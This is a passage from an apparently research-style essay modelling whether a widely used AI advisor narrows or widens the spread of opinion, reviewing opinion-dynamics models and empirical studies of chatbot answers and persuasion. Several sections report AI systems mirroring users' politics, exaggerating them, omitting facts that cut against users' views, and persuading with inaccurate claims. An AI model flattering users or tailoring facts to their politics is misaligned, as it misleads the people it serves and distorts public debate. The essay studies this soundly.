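Stern and Livan's derivation requires symmetric trust, so the advisor would have to give each user as much weight as that user gives the advisor. No widely used advisor can do that, because its weights can only add up to 1. If a million residents each had a reliance of 0.1, the advisor's weights would have to add up to 100,000. Under symmetric trust, the average reliance of a million users could be at most one millionth.

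Stern and Livan simulated only networks in which people have similar numbers of contacts. They nevertheless conclude that their formulas also apply to networks where a few people have very many contacts, and can measure the impact of "major hubs".

An extreme case shows the problem. Suppose 100 people, including the hub, form each new opinion by adding a random push to the hub's last opinion. Stern and Livan's method, with η at 0.001, keeps the total finite by multiplying the hub's opinion by 1/1.001. The trust matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1/1.001, which contributes about 501, and 99 eigenvalues of 0, which contribute 1 each. The total is 600, so the formula gives a diversity of 6.0σ².

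The true total variance is about 501σ² per person, because the hub's opinion drifts that much and everyone else follows it. Eigenvalues describe how long a push lasts, but not how many people it reaches. The formula divides the hub's drift by 100, even though each person takes on all of it.

This drift adds no disagreement. Everyone starts each round from the same opinion and differs from the others only by their latest push, so the spread is 0.99σ², the minimum for 100 people. The formula therefore gives a total variance more than 80 times too small and a spread six times too large.

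The preprint by Stern and Livan gives an upper bound for networks without symmetric trust, which adds up 1/(1 − λᵢλⱼ) for every pair of eigenvalues and divides by the number of people. For this hub the bound is 105σ², but the true total is about five times larger. The proof describes the trust matrix with two matched sets of vectors and assumes that all of them have length 1, which is impossible with a one-way hub. If the vector for the hub's drift has length 1 in one set, its partner in the other set has length 10, which makes the drift's contribution 100 times larger than the proof allows.

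The problem disappears if we treat the advisor as a source outside the network and study only its users. *Opinion Dynamics on Non-Sparse Networks with Community Structure* (Andreou and Olvera-Cravioto, 2024) models the media this way, as external signals that people average with their neighbours' opinions and their own. In the earlier calculations for a shared advisor, the advisor was also an outside source, but trust among its users was still symmetric.

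Even that isn't necessary for the direction of the effect. A push from k rounds ago has passed through the users' network k times, and each time everyone gave the advisor a share r of their weight. The differences that the push still causes between people are therefore (1 − r)ᵏ times as large as they would be without the advisor, whatever the trust matrix. This holds if everyone hears the same answer, relies on it equally and reduces the weight on every other source by the same proportion. It holds even if the advisor learns from its users, because a common answer cancels out of the differences between people.

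One-way influence therefore rules out the published formula for a hub, but only complicates the prediction that a shared advisor narrows opinion.

### Users and non-users

Equal reliance is a more doubtful assumption. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, a survey found that 49% of Americans use chatbots and that most of those who don't are 50 or older.

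Suppose younger and older residents form two camps of equal size, and everyone gives 1% of their weight to the other camp. Both camps start at 5 on the congestion charge. The advisor always answers 9, and only the younger camp consults it, with a reliance of 0.1. After 24 rounds the younger camp averages about 8.5 and the older camp 5.5. An advisor that gives everyone the same answer has therefore created a gap of almost three points between camps that started with the same opinion.

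The gap then closes, because the younger residents pass the advisor's opinion on to the older ones, but it takes about 76 rounds to halve. If residents also had fixed convictions, part of the gap would be permanent. Unequal reliance on the advisor can therefore reverse the prediction for a long time, especially on new questions, where the camps have no old disagreement for the advisor to reduce.

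### What the advisor displaces

A person who gives weight to an AI advisor must give less to their other sources. The model described so far reduces the weight on each of those sources by an equal share. In practice, someone might stop reading a newspaper but go on talking to their family as before.

This matters for the population of 100 groups of 10, where separate groups preserve more diversity than two large camps do under independent noise. The eigenvalue for differences between groups equals the weight each person puts on their own group, because everything else they hear is the same for all groups.

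| Where the advisor's weight comes from | Own group | Wider population | Advisor | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.40σ² |
| Wider population | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 3.40σ² |
| All sources evenly | 0.882 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 1.35σ² |
| Own group | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.34σ² |

If a reliance of 0.02 on the advisor replaces all the weight on the wider population, the spread doesn't change, because people have exchanged one common source for another. But the average now follows the advisor instead of the public. If a reliance of 0.1 is taken from the weight on people's own groups, the spread falls by more than half.

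Displacement can also increase diversity. Suppose a resident used to spend half an hour reading a national newspaper, but now gets the same information from a chatbot in fifteen minutes and spends the other fifteen with friends. If everyone did this, the 0.02 weight might split into 0.01 for the advisor and 0.01 for their own group. The weight on the group would rise to 0.99 and the spread to 5.87σ². Opinion would become more diverse because people would hear less from outside their group.

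GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reports that people have begun to use chatbots instead of traditional search engines for some of their news. The share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. But Press Gazette (2026) reports that this use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

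Search engines list links to many outlets, while a chatbot gives an answer that readers can accept without opening any of them. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). So the advisor may replace both the search engine and the newspapers it linked to. This would remove a source of difference between the two camps if each used to find its own newspapers, but it would hardly make their opinions more alike if both used to find the same few.

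Friends and family seem harder for a chatbot to replace. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends and 61% for parents (Insurance Journal, 2026). Only 37% said the same of psychologists, so a chatbot may be more likely to replace a professional than a friend.

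American surveys show similar results. One in five Americans aged 18 to 29 have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew survey cited in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 11% of people who use AI as a companion would rather talk to it than to friends or family, while 59% prefer friends or family.

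None of these surveys measured whose opinions people now take less seriously, and the questions about friends concern personal problems, not politics. If chatbots mainly replace search and national news, the spread of opinion could fall much less than in the table that assumes they displace all sources evenly. This would weaken the prediction but not reverse it, unless people also withdraw into their own groups.

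### Opinions too distant to count

In the DeGroot model, the weight people give an opinion doesn't depend on how much they disagree with it. Bounded confidence models drop this assumption. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. The trust matrix then changes every round, so no fixed set of eigenvalues describes how disagreement fades.

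Suppose Ana's opinion is 4, Ben's is 6, and the advisor always answers 8. Both people ignore any opinion more than 2 points from their own, so at first Ben listens to the advisor and Ana doesn't. Anyone who listens to the advisor gives it a weight of r and divides the rest equally among the people they listen to, including themselves.

| Reliance r | Ana after one round | Ben after one round | Final opinions | Final spread |
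|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.15 and 5.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6.2 | 8 and 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.4 | 5 and 8 | 2.25 |

At a reliance of 0.1, Ana pulls Ben away from the advisor, and neither listens to it again. At 0.4, Ben moves towards the advisor slowly enough for Ana to follow, until she is close enough to listen to it herself. At 0.8, Ben moves so far in one round that he and Ana stop listening to each other, and the spread more than doubles from its starting value of 1.

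Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found the same pattern in simulations with 50 ordinary people and a source that never changes its opinion. Opinions ranged from 0 to 1, and the source's opinion was 0.9. The source could be a group of radicals or a single leader who counts as much as several people, so it could also represent an advisor that always gives the same answer.

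At some levels of open-mindedness, a weak source persuaded nobody, a stronger one persuaded everybody, and a still stronger one failed to persuade some people. In a variant of the model where contact with the source also made people less open-minded, the source persuaded everyone only when the population was much more open-minded.

The results come from one evenly spaced set of starting opinions, run once for each combination of settings. Hegselmann warns that the regular spacing may hide important effects. The reversal also requires a source strong enough to pull its nearest listeners away from everyone else, and a chatbot that people consult occasionally may not be.

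### A common message that leaves more diversity

Political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of culture raises a similar puzzle. People sit on a grid, and each has a position on several issues, with a fixed number of options per issue. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of issues on which they agree, so neighbours who agree on nothing never influence each other. When two neighbours do interact, one copies the other's position on one issue where they differ.

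*Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci, 2005) adds a mass-media message that acts as an extra, unchanging neighbour for everyone. In each round, a randomly chosen person attends to the message with probability B and to an ordinary neighbour otherwise. The researchers ran the model with 2,500 people, ten issues and 35 options per issue.

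Without a message, everyone ended up with the same culture, which could be any of the possible ones. With a weak message, everyone adopted the message's culture. But when the strength of the message, B, exceeded about 0.05, several cultures survived, and their number grew as B increased. According to González-Avella and colleagues, this happens because people who already share something with the message adopt the rest of it so quickly that they lose what they had in common with their neighbours.

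Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, offer a simpler explanation. Some people start with nothing in common with the message, so it cannot influence them directly. With F issues and q options for each issue, their share is (1 − 1/q)ᶠ. This is about 33% in Peres and Fontanari's simulations, which have five issues and five options, and about 75% in those by González-Avella and colleagues.

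Such people can still adopt the message's positions through their neighbours. Once a neighbour who has adopted part of the message passes on one of its positions, the message can directly influence the person who received it. But a stronger message leaves less time for talking with neighbours, so more people never get that first position. The extra diversity arises because the message displaces the conversations that would have spread it.

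In all of Peres and Fontanari's simulations, the largest group had adopted the message and was bigger than all the other groups together, which averaged about three members each. A count of surviving cultures would therefore show more diversity even though most people agree with the message. Peres and Fontanari also argue that the threshold for B exists only because the simulated populations are small, and that in a very large population even a very weak message leaves some people out.

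An AI advisor doesn't have to leave these people out, because it can look for common ground with each user. In *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, Rodríguez and Moreno (2010) simulated a "clever" medium of this kind, which always has some chance of influencing a person. In their model, people consider several sources at once and adopt the most common position among them. As the medium became stronger, more people ended up with the same culture. When people had four neighbours and the medium had at least a 25% chance of getting each person's attention, the largest culture included at least 70% of the population at every level of initial diversity tested. With twelve neighbours, the largest culture was much smaller in populations that started out more diverse.

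A chatbot is more like this medium than a broadcast, as long as it uses common ground to lead everyone to the same position. If it only mirrors its users' views, it keeps their attention without making their opinions more alike.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Television viewers hear about the congestion charge whether or not they want to, but chatbot users usually have to ask about it, and people who have made up their minds may see no reason to.

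In the group of five residents at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the two at the ends account for nine tenths of the spread. If only the three in the middle ask an advisor, which answers 9, and they give it a reliance of 0.1, they move to 4.5, 5.4 and 6.3. The spread then falls from 4 to 3.96, whereas it would fall to 3.24 if all five asked. An advisor could therefore have many users and hardly narrow opinion if most of them are undecided, though it could still decide a close referendum. AI systems that edit other people's posts avoid this limit because they also reach readers who never asked for advice.

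Users also choose what to ask. The shopkeeper might ask how to object to the charge, while the cyclist asks which cities have cut traffic with a charge, so they get different information even from a chatbot that never flatters anyone. In the model, this has the same effect as partial mirroring. It weakens the prediction, but would reverse it only if people's questions determined almost everything they heard.

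### Averages and arguments

The network model treats an answer as a number that people average with their own. Experiments give this some support. In one by Becker and colleagues, people mostly moved part of the way towards the answer they saw, but that answer was a number without any reasons. Stern and Livan point out that large-scale tests are difficult because researchers need data on who influences whom and on how opinions change over time. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) also describes real-world tests of the DeGroot model as limited. Groups of language models don't follow the averaging rule. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) found that eight small models often moved outside the range of the opinions they had seen, or away from the other opinion.

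A chatbot's answer usually contains reasons, and weighing reasons can have very different results from averaging opinions. Suppose one resident thinks the charge has a 5% chance of reducing traffic, and another thinks it has a 20% chance. The advisor tells both that traffic fell in a similar city, and both consider this four times as likely if such charges work as if they don't. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds by four. The first resident's estimate rises from 5% to about 17% and the second's from 20% to 50%, so the gap between them grows from 15 percentage points to about 33.

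Both residents heard the same thing, trusted it equally and reasoned correctly. Averaging with equal reliance on the advisor could never have moved them apart. If they had started at 50% and 80%, the same evidence would have taken them to 80% and 94%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 14. In both cases, the evidence leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged. Shared evidence shifts the average, but whether it also narrows the spread in percentages depends on where people start.

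Repeating an argument also has less effect than the averaging model implies. In the model, the advisor pulls people towards its answer again in every round, so even a reliance of 0.01 eventually brings everyone to that answer. But an argument that people have already taken into account gives them no reason to move again. An advisor with only a few good arguments would therefore soon stop changing opinions, unless people forgot they had already heard them.

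Arguments can also bring people together faster than averaging does. Suppose the cyclist supports the charge because she knows it would cut traffic, and the shopkeeper opposes it because she knows small shops would lose some trade. Neither has heard the other's argument. If they agree on how much each fact matters, a single answer containing both could bring them into full agreement, whereas averaging with a reliance of 0.1 would close only part of the gap.

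Two people may know all the same facts and still disagree, because one cares more about clean air and the other about her shop's trade. An advisor that only supplies facts then has nothing to add. To bring them closer, it would have to change how much they value clean air and trade.

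## Whether users of AI systems hear the same thing

A shared advisor narrows opinion in the network model because its answer doesn't depend on who asks. Researchers have used two methods to test whether real AI systems behave this way. Some put the same request to many models many times and compare the answers. Others keep the question the same and vary what the system knows about the person asking.

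### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests that came from real chatbot conversations and had no single right answer. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that encourage variety, and the researchers scored how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar. The average score for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81.

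Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they show some similarity beyond what comes from answering the same request. Neither team compared the models with people, who might also repeat one another.

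Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The share was 90.2% in 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 other models. The remaining answers compared time to things such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. This result doesn't depend on the similarity score.

An advisor with one dominant answer and a few random exceptions would still work as a hub, because random variation between answers adds very little to the spread of opinions. But most requests in these studies were for creative writing, so the studies provide little evidence about political advice.

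### Different companies, similar politics

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, with three wordings of each question. All the models took the same side on several issues, but on others one model differed from the rest. For example, only Gemini didn't support international intervention to protect human rights. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair that agreed on every issue. Five models changed their stance on some issues when the wording changed, so a few of the differences between models may be due to phrasing.

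At the University of Campinas in Brazil, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*. They asked 21 models to rate statements about Brazilian politics, and 20 scored left of the midpoint when they had no information about the user. AI models had written the statements, and the right-wing statements may have been harder to agree with, so the midpoint isn't a reliable centre. The similarity between the models is therefore more informative than the direction of their lean.

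People who use different AI products may still hear the same view if the products give similar answers. Suppose people in the suburbs use one company's chatbot and people in the centre use another's. In the earlier example of rival advisors, the lasting gap between the camps was 85% of the distance between the advisors' answers. If both chatbots rate the charge at 7, that distance is zero, and the two chatbots have the same effect as one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another because companies share sources of training data or train on text generated by other models, but the companies don't publish enough to settle this.

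Some AI products differ in how they influence users' politics. According to a Financial Times analysis that the news site Hvylya summarises, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek push users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, while Grok pushes them towards the centre-right.

The differences are wider across regions and languages. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 public figures in up to six languages, then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. This method avoids asking models for their opinions, which often gives inconsistent results. Western models were relatively positive about people known for supporting equality, minority groups and human rights, while models from Arab countries were relatively negative about them. The ratings in English, French and Spanish, averaged over all the models,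 were closely correlated. American models also differed from one another, mainly over progressive values.

The models' responses date from late 2024, so the details may have changed. But the results suggest that AI systems worldwide offer more variety than people in one city are likely to encounter, since most residents use a few products in the same language.

### Answers that follow the user's politics

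Soares and colleagues then repeated their test with one extra sentence, which told the model that the user identified with the political left or right. The users were simulated. The models rated 56 pairs of opposing statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

All 21 models moved towards the user's side. Most favoured left-wing statements when they had no information about the user and right-wing ones when the user was on the right. They moved most on the economy and security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models didn't move significantly more or less than smaller ones.

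Telling the model the user's side also made its ratings more extreme, with fewer neutral answers and more strong disagreement. A moderate described only as someone who "identifies with the left" might get an answer further left than their own opinion. This would be exaggeration, which widens the spread of opinion far more than mirroring does. But the test may overstate the problem, because a model given a single fact about a user could treat it as a hint about how to answer.

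Real users more often reveal their politics indirectly. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had AI-driven test users talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and adapted most to users with extreme views. These percentages don't show how strong the mirroring is, because a chatbot that moves slightly counts the same as one that changes sides.

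*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports an experiment that allows a rough estimate. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, a simulated user chatted about a topic and gave opinions on it, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 10. Timoneda counted an answer that described both sides without choosing one as a refusal.

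The table compares answers given to users at opposite ends of the debate and shows how many points the average answer moved towards the user's side. The figures come from straight lines fitted to the scores and leave out refusals.

| System | Pineapple on pizza | Abortion | Refusals on abortion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 92% | 0.1 |
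| Grok 4.3 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 85% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7 | 6.1 | 76% | 0.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 78% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6 | – | 100% | 0.8 |

All six systems agreed with the user about pizza, where agreeing does the developer no harm. On climate change, four gave almost the same answer to everyone, but Grok played down the problem for sceptics, and Gemma avoided taking a position in about half of its answers to them. All six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it.

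On abortion, most systems usually declined to take a side, which also means users hear the same thing. But whether a system takes a side can depend on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. The abortion figures for systems that mostly refuse are uncertain because they rest on few answers (65 in Claude's case).

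Mirroring can be one-sided and can change with an update. In February 2026, Grok 3 moved towards both liberal and conservative users on abortion, when it answered. By July, Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the average answer changed only from 5.1 to 4.7. One-sided mirroring can affect average opinion as well as the spread. If conservatives hear agreement while liberals hear a neutral answer, the advisor pulls only the liberals towards the middle, and average opinion shifts to the right.

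### Group labels and personal opinions

A system can react to the group a user belongs to or to what the user says. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items for simulated users. Some prompts described the user's political group, some gave a personal opinion with no group label, and some included both.

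All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards the user's stated opinion, but the models that reacted most to group labels tended to react least to opinions. When a user in the group "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position, two models moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to 10.

In the network model, a system that reacts to users' opinions is a personal mirror, while one that reacts to their labels is an advisor tuned to a group. An advisor tuned to a group can pull dissenters back towards their own camp. For example, if most suburban residents oppose the congestion charge, it could pull a resident who supports the charge towards opposing it. A test that used only stated opinions would miss this effect.

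### How answers change during a conversation

The simulated users in these studies couldn't change their minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans and measured influence in both directions between people and a chatbot. Each participant was assigned one of 50 controversial topics and stated an opinion on it. One group read a statement that argued against their opinion. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose them. For half of the debaters, the chatbot also received personal details, such as their age, education, general political opinions and initial argument.

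On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by 0.75 points on average after reading the statement, 0.87 after debating the standard chatbot and 0.93 after debating the personalised one. The differences between these averages could easily be due to chance. The standard chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points and the personalised one's by 1.48. The average gap between person and chatbot halved, from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot's position changed.

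An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to oppose its user, so it has less room to move towards the user's view. The result still matters, because users who start with the same answer can end up with different ones as their conversations go on. Timoneda found a similar build-up in DeepSeek, whose replies leaned further towards the user with each opinion the user gave on abortion. By the fourth opinion, the replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, although DeepSeek then usually refused to answer the direct question. Tests that ask a single question may therefore underestimate mirroring.

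Participants in the CHI study noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to them but underestimated how far. They also rated the personalised version as no more sycophantic than the standard one. Both findings count against the optimistic view that users know how much a chatbot mirrors them and can allow for it.

### Tone, facts and final stance

A chatbot can sympathise with a shopkeeper and congratulate a cyclist, yet give both the same opinion of a congestion charge. It can also give them different facts alongside that opinion. Studies of mirroring, in which a chatbot adapts its answers to the user, often measure only one of tone, opinion and facts.

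The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann involved 1,500 real people and measured both the chatbot's tone and its arguments. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision before some of them consulted the chatbot. In all 30 tasks, the chatbot was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical, but in only 23 did it give significantly more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

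Over all the tasks, it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, so about 62 of every 100 arguments supported the user. If the shopkeeper and the cyclist got this treatment, each would hear arguments both for and against the charge, but in different proportions.

The selection was more one-sided in some of the other tests. Fu and colleagues had AI judges check whether each answer left out one side's facts or arguments. They found omissions in 9% of answers when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it had the user's group, 28% when it had the user's opinion and 39% when it had both. The chatbots in *AI Pandering* expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts, depending on the user's politics. They also recommended different news sources, so users could keep getting different information after the conversation ends.

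The Campinas study let the models reply only with one of five ratings, so it measured only their final stance and can't show which facts they would have mentioned. La Banca (2026) nevertheless writes in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon'*, an article for the research agency FAPESP, that the models omitted facts that conflicted with the user's view.

A friendly tone alone does not change the network model's prediction, because users still average the same answer with their own opinions. A change in the final stance counts as mirroring in the model. A slanted selection of facts is harder to represent, because the opinions of two users who hear the same verdict may still diverge if one learns only about lost trade and the other only about cleaner air.

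### Memory and personalisation

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so a user's politics can affect an answer long after the user last mentioned them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this with ChatGPT's memory and its custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves. The researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers followed the politics ChatGPT had inferred. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave left-leaning users.

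Timoneda found less of this spillover within a single conversation. When a simulated user discussed abortion and then asked about gun control, only Grok's answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion. Memory may have a stronger effect because it can combine opinions on many subjects, but the two experiments also used different versions of the systems, which could explain the difference.

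Accurate advice can depend on a user's circumstances, so some personalisation of this kind is appropriate. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI systems, therefore counts only cases where stored beliefs or personal attributes inappropriately influence an answer that should be neutral and factual. By that standard, a chatbot may use what it remembers about the shopkeeper's business to estimate her costs, but not to decide whether such charges reduce traffic.

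### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political even-handedness. As Timoneda describes them, OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions, each with a different political slant, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its models pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both tests use single questions rather than conversations, and they vary the slant of the request, not what the system knows about the user.

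A chatbot can be even-handed in this sense and still mirror its users. It could do well on paired prompts by arguing equally well for whichever side the user requested, which is what a debating student needs. But if it also gave the shopkeeper and the cyclist whichever advice they seemed to want, it would treat the two sides equally and keep their opinions apart. OpenAI's test comes closer to detecting such mirroring, since a slanted question reveals something about the person asking.

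Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's account of its test covers how to treat a user whose politics the system has inferred. He proposes that developers report which users get an answer from each new model and how much the answer changes with their views.

Another proposal is to personalise less. An MIT study of 16 million AI responses about an election found that models can be sensitive to steering (reported in Fortune, 2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that a chatbot could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. This would give users a common starting point, but the CHI study suggests that much of what they share could disappear within ten minutes.

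### Part hub, part mirror

A real advisor is therefore partly a hub and partly a mirror, in proportions that depend on the topic. Timoneda's results allow a rough estimate of these proportions. If users at opposite ends of the abortion debate stand at 0 and 10, GPT-5.5's answer shifts by 0.32 points for each point of difference between users, and DeepSeek's, when it answers, shifts by 0.61. On climate change, the shift is close to zero for most systems. If the users stood at 1 and 9 instead, the abortion figures would rise to about 0.4 and 0.77.

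In the example with 100 small groups, an advisor makes disagreements between groups last longer only if mirroring exceeds 0.98. At a reliance of 0.1, an advisor that mirrors as much as GPT-5.5 did on abortion would lower the spread from 3.40σ² to 1.50σ², nearly as far as one that gives everyone the same answer (1.35σ²). This much mirroring therefore weakens the predicted narrowing of opinion but doesn't reverse it. The extreme ratings in the Campinas study are a reason for caution, because an advisor that exaggerates its users' views could widen the spread.

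The proportions also depend on how much users reveal. Someone who asks one question without giving any background mostly gets the common answer. Someone who has argued with the chatbot for ten minutes, or whose opinions it has stored for months, gets more of their own view back. People who rely heavily on a chatbot probably also tell it the most about themselves, which would weaken the hub further.

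Suppose half the residents have a reliance of 0.3 and get answers that are nine tenths mirror and one tenth common, while the other half have a reliance of 0.01 and get only the common answer. The common part of the advice then receives 3% of the heavy users' weight and 1% of the light users', or 2% on average. Multiplying the average reliance by the average common share of the answers would instead give 8.5%, about four times the actual figure.

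## Whether people's opinions move closer together

An advisor that gives a million residents the same answer brings their opinions closer together only if it changes what they think. To test this, researchers have to measure how far apart people's opinions are before and after they consult an AI system, with a comparison group that doesn't consult one. Few have done this. Most researchers in this field study how persuasive AI systems are, so they compare average opinions.

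The average opinion can shift while the spread of opinions shrinks, grows or stays the same. When the five residents at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 all move up one point, their average rises from 5 to 6 and the spread, measured as variance, stays at 4. The average also rises to 6 if they end up at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which halves the spread, or at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which doubles it.

### Shifts in average opinion

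*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. After about nine minutes of conversation, participants were 9.4 points closer to that position on average than a control group. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by almost 12 points.

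A month after participants had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's own convictions would pull them back in this way after a single conversation.

Giving the model information about the participant so it could tailor its arguments added less than half a point on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. An advisor can therefore be persuasive while telling everyone much the same thing. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated shift rose to 15.9 points, but about 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate.

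These results are averages, but one of them suggests that opinions moved closer together. Participants who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Everyone else must have moved less than 9.4 points on average, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by more than 5.8 points. The averaging model predicts this narrowing when everyone hears the same message.

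Some of the narrowing may come from the scale, since a person who starts at 95 can't rise by more than 5 points. People within each group may also have responded very differently from one another, which would widen the spread of opinions. But these experiments are the closest large-scale test of an advisor with one message for everyone, and they suggest that such an advisor brings supporters and opponents closer together.

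Writing assistants can also shift opinion, even without a conversation. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one experiment, people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some of them saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests.

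On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and used four new topics, including the death penalty and fracking. People again moved towards the tool's position, and warning them about its bias made no difference. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts.

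Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a concern that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. The results support that concern for the average opinion, but they don't show whether opinions moved closer together, because an average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved by half a point or that only people who disagreed with the tool's position moved.

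In these experiments, the researchers chose the AI system's position, but a chatbot may also shift opinion when nobody has given it a position. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 British participants whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When the chatbot had no instructions about which side to take, participants still moved towards the view that feminism hadn't gone far enough. When it had instructions to hold a position, they moved more readily towards that view than towards the opposite one. A chatbot can therefore lean to one side by default, as the third view of a shared advisor assumes.

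Two other studies also estimate average effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares language models with human persuaders. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) looks at behaviour such as signing petitions. It also analyses prior supporters separately from everyone else, which is a step towards measuring convergence.

### The spread before and after a conversation

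Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the spread of opinions directly in *DeliberationBench*, an experiment to find out whether chatbots influence people in the same way as careful discussion with other citizens. Their standard of comparison was the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers of such a poll survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

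Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some came from the *America in One Room* polls, on issues such as taxes, voting and energy. The others came from a forum run by Meta on how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated a set of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot and rated them again.

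Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel as a control group. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had them said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views.

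Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the content of the conversations must have mattered. But the spread moved the other way:

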